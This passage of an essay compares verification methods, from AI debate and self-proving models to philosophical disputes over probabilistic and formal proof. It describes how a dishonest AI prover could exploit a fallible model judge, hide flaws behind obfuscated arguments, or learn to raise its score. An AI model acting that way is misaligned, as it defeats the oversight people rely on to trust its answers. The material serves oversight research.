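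The soundness theorem is proved, but nobody has tested whether people can meet its conditions. Zhang and colleagues point out that c must hold even when a prover gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. A reviewer's average success rate can't show that c holds in those cases.

### Debate

Some tasks require human judgement at many steps, for example deciding which studies in a literature review have serious flaws. The main theorems about interactive proofs with one prover don't apply to such tasks, because they require the whole computation to be expressed mathematically. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which a second prover argues against the first.

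Their original theorem allowed both provers unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved versions in which the honest prover needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. They describe a task as a long series of steps, some of which ask an "oracle", a black box that stands for human judgement. Their simplest protocol works like this:

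1. Prover A writes out every step.
2. Prover B names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking for a human judgement if necessary.

If A is right and has followed the procedure, every step B could name will pass. If A's result is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B can name it. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The protocol also lets the participants question separate copies of each prover, whose answers must be consistent. Without such copies, A can state the situation halfway through the task, B can choose the half it disputes, and they can repeat this until one step remains.

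People often disagree, so another theorem treats each judgement as a probability. A might predict that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in a study. If B objects, the verifier asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The theorem covers only tasks where changing the judgements' probabilities by up to some small amount changes the final result's probability by at most K times that amount. The number of judgements grows with K², and even for K = 1, the published constants require about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

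These theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Suppose the judge is instead a language model that wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand. In an argument of 10,000 correct steps, it would almost certainly reject some, and a dishonest B can win by naming one of them. Debate can therefore make a small error rate much more damaging, because the opponent chooses which step the judge decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with a judge that is wrong on some questions.

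The theorems also require at least one prover to play the honest strategy well, which includes predicting human judgements accurately. This matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would consult no people and would trust A's answer unless B objects. Even an honest B may be unable to find the flaw, because a dishonest prover can quickly write an argument that would take an honest opponent an impractical amount of computation to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids it only for tasks where a person could, with enough time, check every step. The debate theorems therefore rest on assumptions about the judge and the debaters that nobody has shown to hold for real models.

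Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover, although earlier work shows that no single-prover protocol can handle every task that relies on an oracle. Their protocol works if the result would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements, and in one version the number it checks is proportional to 1/ε. This might suit an average over thousands of ratings. It does not suit a contract that one misplaced comma can ruin, or a mathematical proof that a single wrong step can invalidate. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question to add redundancy, which helps only if those people don't all make the same mistake.

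### Models that prove their own answers

*Models that Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) avoids the problem of an unreliable verifier by training only the prover. The self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it to a conventional, hand-written verifier. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, soundness must hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over a population of inputs.

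The greatest common divisor shows how this can work. Suppose a model claims that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, and offers the equation

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. The verifier's soundness error is therefore 0. If the model had answered 9, for example, it could not have completed the proof, because every sum or difference of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

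Suppose the model finds a valid proof for 90% of the pairs in a test, and users then send it larger numbers on which it succeeds only 30% of the time. Users will get fewer answers, but every accepted answer will still be right. If a verifier uses random checks instead, it may occasionally accept a wrong answer, but the probability of that has a proven upper bound.

Self-proving models are the only approach in this section whose guarantee for each accepted answer is proved without an untested assumption about a model's or a person's judgement, but they apply to a much narrower range of questions. Chen and colleagues note that the method is for computations that already have interactive proofs, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that it relies on a hand-crafted verifier instead of a learned one. Nobody knows how to write such a verifier to judge the quality of a summary or find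 the flaws in a medical study.

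## Whether proof and reliable judgement differ in degree or in kind

A proof checker can have a bug, a randomised test can give a wrong result by chance, and a model judge can approve a wrong answer. These verifiers may differ only in how often they err, in which case an accurate enough judge would be as good as a proof, or a proof may offer something that accuracy cannot replace. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this decades before language models could grade answers, first over program verification and then over randomised tests for prime numbers.

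### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, writes it up if they find it believable, and sends it to referees. Readers then restate the theorem, generalise it and use it in their own work, and confidence grows with each success.

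Mathematicians also correct each other's mistakes, though this can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a flaw in the other's. Opinion moved towards the American result only when a third group reached the same result.

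De Millo and colleagues expected program verification to fail because nobody would read the proofs. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the result on faith, and might then leave out safeguards. They also predicted that no verifier would ever approve a large, realistic program.

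seL4 and CompCert show that this prediction was wrong. Reading has also turned out to matter less than they thought. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had read all of it. The communities still relied on experts to vet the definitions, but nobody had to judge whether each step followed from the ones before.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the article in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the article made excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions, and that it presented a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in it naively. His criticism seems fair. De Millo and colleagues were right, for example, that the requirements for a program start out informal, so an informal step must connect them to the specification. But their main argument, which is about how people come to believe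 theorems, doesn't show that validity is a matter of degree. Kempe's proof was invalid for all eleven years that people believed it.

### When ordinary proofs err too

The philosopher Don Fallis argued more directly for a difference of degree in a 1997 article. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he summarised the article's question as whether conventional proofs have any role in acquiring knowledge that probabilistic proofs can't fill. He was inclined to think they don't, and wanted leading journals to publish results confirmed by probabilistic methods.

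The main example in Fallis (2002), *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, is Michael Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime. The test picks numbers below n at random and checks whether each is a "witness", a number with a property that proves n is not prime. If n is not prime, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. In that case, the chance that 20 random picks include no witness is at most 4⁻²⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion. This is the same bound as for 40 rounds of Freivalds' check.

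The traditional alternative, trial division, divides n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. It is always right if carried out without mistakes, but people and machines make mistakes. Fallis argues that Rabin's test can be more reliable because it needs far fewer calculations.

Another reason to agree with him is that a single slip can make trial division give the wrong answer. If n is the product of two large primes, only the division by the smaller one reveals that n is not prime. If slips occur independently once in a million calculations, trial division wrongly passes such a number about once in a million times. Rabin's test wrongly passes it only if all 20 picks miss, which happens less than once in a trillion times.

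In another post, *Probabilistic proofs*, Fallis acknowledged that reliability alone doesn't settle the matter, because conventional proofs might have some other benefit for knowledge. One of several candidates he considered is certainty, but the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, is about 10,000 pages long and almost certainly contains errors. Another is certainty provided nobody has made a mistake. According to Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Fallis replied that published proofs don't offer even this, because they often skip steps. Kurt Gödel, for instance, only sketched a crucial part of the proof of his second incompleteness theorem.

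This reply doesn't apply to a Lean proof, which has no missing steps. If the kernel works and the axioms are true, the theorem is true. Rabin's test can pass a number that isn't prime even when the computer works perfectly and the choices are random. A judge can likewise approve a wrong proof without any malfunction. Fallis showed that mathematicians don't apply one consistent standard to published proofs, but the other methods still lack the guarantee that a formal proof gives.

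Confidence in a formal proof is still a matter of degree, because trust in the checker is partly empirical, as the kernel bugs of 2026 show. But when developers fix a bug in the checker, they can recheck every old proof and learn which ones depended on it. A judge's mistake often has no identifiable cause, and retraining the judge may correct one mistake while introducing others.

### Abstract programs and running machines

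The philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He held that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. He thought a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) explains his argument that a proof about an abstract program can't guarantee what the physical program in a computer's memory will do.

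In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) replied that verification researchers had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that Fetzer's argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that he had found the claim of such a guarantee in work by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He denied calling verification useless, but thought that nobody should pursue it believing that it can guarantee performance.

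Fetzer's narrow point is correct, and careful verification work allows for it. The seL4 proof, for example, lists the hardware among its assumptions. But verification is impossible in his sense only if it must provide an absolute guarantee. Verification began more modestly. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct using what are now called invariants.

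The argument is also weaker against mathematics than against software. Users of an operating system care about what a physical machine does, so a faulty chip can make the proved claim useless to them. The Riemann hypothesis isn't about a machine, so a faulty chip can spoil only one run of a proof check, which people can repeat on other computers.

### Convincing a reader who trusts nobody

Easwaran accepted Fallis's objections for the sake of argument and proposed a different criterion, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without needing to know who wrote them or how the author found them.

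Suppose an author claims that n is prime and publishes 100 numbers that Rabin's test found to be non-witnesses. If n isn't prime, up to a quarter of the numbers below n may be non-witnesses, so a dishonest author could have collected 100 of them. The author knows whether the numbers were chosen at random, but the reader has to take the author's word for it. But a single witness proves that n isn't prime, no matter who found it or how.

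The author could instead take the numbers from a fixed list, such as the digits of π. But if the argument needs only some prime from a large set, the author could search for an n that passes with that list. Using a hash to derive a long list from n, as in Fiat and Shamir's method, could make that search impractical, but the reader would then have to trust the hash function instead of the author.

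In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) objects that readers don't need the author's numbers. An author can write that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and suggest that readers run Rabin's test for as many rounds as they like. Ordinary proofs also leave work to readers, some of whom might confirm that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying and others by comparing the decimals.

Easwaran had anticipated this reply. He argues that readers who choose new random numbers obtain new evidence and don't receive the author's proof. The test is therefore reproducible, like an experiment, but not transferable. Jackson is right that nobody has to trust the author, but each sceptical reader has to run the test again, while one written proof can convince them all. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on transferability, since the natural sciences do well without it.

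A Lean proof of 17 million lines is hard to classify under Easwaran's definition. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days, and nobody could follow the argument at that speed. Easwaran regarded computer proofs as borderline because readers can check any part they choose but must rely on a machine for the whole. Although the Lean proof doesn't strictly transfer to a human reader, it does transfer to any suitable checker, which can examine exactly the same steps without relying on the author.

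*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* gives another argument for a difference in kind. If passing a probabilistic test is enough to know that n is prime, the odds alone should be enough to know that a lottery ticket will lose. Most epistemologists deny that the odds are enough. However, Easwaran points out that the odds are the same for winning and losing tickets, while the result of Rabin's test depends strongly on whether n is prime.

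The lottery is a better comparison for a judge that approves everything, since its approval doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a written argument has 100 steps, each correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.00004. For all 100 steps to be correct with probability 0.99, each step would have to be correct with probability about 0.9999.

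A 1% error rate at each step of a 100-step argument doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is ever correct, because the errors may not be independent. The argument would be correct 99% of the time if the errors always occurred together, but it would never be correct if each step failed in a different 1% of cases.

Lemmas that a proof checker accepts combine without this loss. Whenever the trusted base is right, every accepted lemma is true, so

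P(all the lemmas are true) ≥ P(the trusted base is right).

If someone is 99.9% sure of the trusted base, they can be at least that sure that all the checked lemmas are correct, whether there are ten or ten million. The checker also confirms that each later proof uses a lemma exactly as it was proved. Easwaran, citing Fallis's work, reports that mathematicians writing ordinary papers sometimes cite a known theorem in a slightly altered form that nobody has verified.

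De Millo and colleagues doubted that a large verification could be built from many small ones, since changing one line of a program can break it in unpredictable ways. This is a problem for software whose specification keeps changing. But the Riemann library combines results from all its modules into one proof, and its theorems don't need regular updates.

The advantage is smaller when the combined results have separate sources of error. Suppose ten formal results each have a 5% chance of resting on an unfaithful translation. If these errors are independent, the chance that all ten translations are faithful is only about 60%, even if the proofs are perfect.

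Fallis considered composition and replied that errors can build up in deductive proofs too, since those aren't absolutely certain either. This is a good reply for proofs on paper. Randomised tests also combine well when their error is tiny. Across a million of the 20-pick tests above, the chance that any wrongly passes a number is at most about one in 1.1 million. On this point, a judge that is wrong 1% of the time differs from Rabin's test only in degree, but the difference is large enough to rule out long chains of reasoning that rely on the judge at every step.

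### What kind of evidence a verdict is

A bare score of 0.97 from a model judge works like testimony. Someone who relies on it is like a person outside a field who asks a specialist whether a theorem is true. Neither can evaluate the reasons behind the answer, so only the reliability of the source matters. People often know a specialist's record on similar questions, but a judge's record may come from answers quite different from the one it is scoring.

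If an evaluator has measured a judge's error rates, the judge's verdict is more like an instrument reading. A thermometer doesn't give reasons either, and people trust it because someone has checked it against known temperatures. This is usually the best description of a calibrated judge, but unlike a liquid whose temperature is being measured, a prover may learn to raise its score.

Easwaran requires a probabilistic proof to have a known probability of passing the test both if the claim is true and if it is false. Rabin's primality test has a proven bound on the chance that any given composite number passes. Millions of successful cases of Goldbach's conjecture give no such bound, because nobody knows how likely this success would be if the conjecture were false. A calibrated judge falls between the two, because its probabilities are estimates for a sampled population. Making fewer mistakes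 than human referees is therefore not enough to extend Fallis's case for Rabin's test to a judge.

A judge's written reasoning can turn its verdict into an argument. To test whether it has, one can remove the verdict and any mention of the judge, then ask whether the remaining text would convince an expert. The text can pass this test if it gives a specific objection to one step, but not if it only states that every step follows.

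Written reasoning therefore makes a rejection transferable more often than an approval. An approval can transfer if the judge fills in every gap to give a complete proof, but the expert is then relying on that proof rather than on the judge's accuracy. The judge's stated reasons may also be invented, which doesn't affect an objection the expert can check but makes a general assurance that the proof is sound even less informative.

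### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². One can prove this by induction, because adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². One can also draw a square of dots with n rows and n columns. Adding a row, a column and a corner takes 2n + 1 more dots and makes the next square. Both arguments establish the result, but many people find the drawing explains it better.

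Fallis thinks understanding is valuable but not required, since trial division shows that a number is prime without giving much insight into why. De Millo and colleagues give understanding more weight. They quote the mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki, for whom checking every step of a proof isn't enough to understand it.

Commentators on recent machine proofs distinguish truth from understanding. Sutherland was almost certain that the Riemann proof is right, while Maynard noted that no human fully understood it. Buzzard's four questions about a Lean proof do not include whether anyone has read it. Le Duc and Liberti were warier in 2025, but they worried about mistranslated statements rather than unread proofs. The Clay Institute requires general acceptance among mathematicians, which is closer to the older view of proof as a social process.

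People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Rabin's test grew out of Gary Miller's 1976 test, which makes no random choices. The guarantee of Miller's test depended on the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's library also proves. Under that hypothesis, if n isn't prime, it has a witness no larger than about twice the square of its natural logarithm. For a 30-digit number, this means checking fewer than 10,000 candidates. If none is a witness, n is prime, and a sceptical reader can repeat the same checks. Programmers can rely on this result without following any of the 17 million lines.

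Mathematicians need to understand the methods to extend them to other problems. De Millo and colleagues describe how mathematicians came to understand forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in set theory in the 1960s. At first hardly anyone understood his proof. Others then reinterpreted the technique in algebraic terms and connected it with familiar ideas in logic, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely. Rubinstein's draft explaining the Riemann proof is an early attempt at the same kind of work. A proof checker can't determine whether his explanation succeeds, because that depends on whether other mathematicians understand the methods after reading it.
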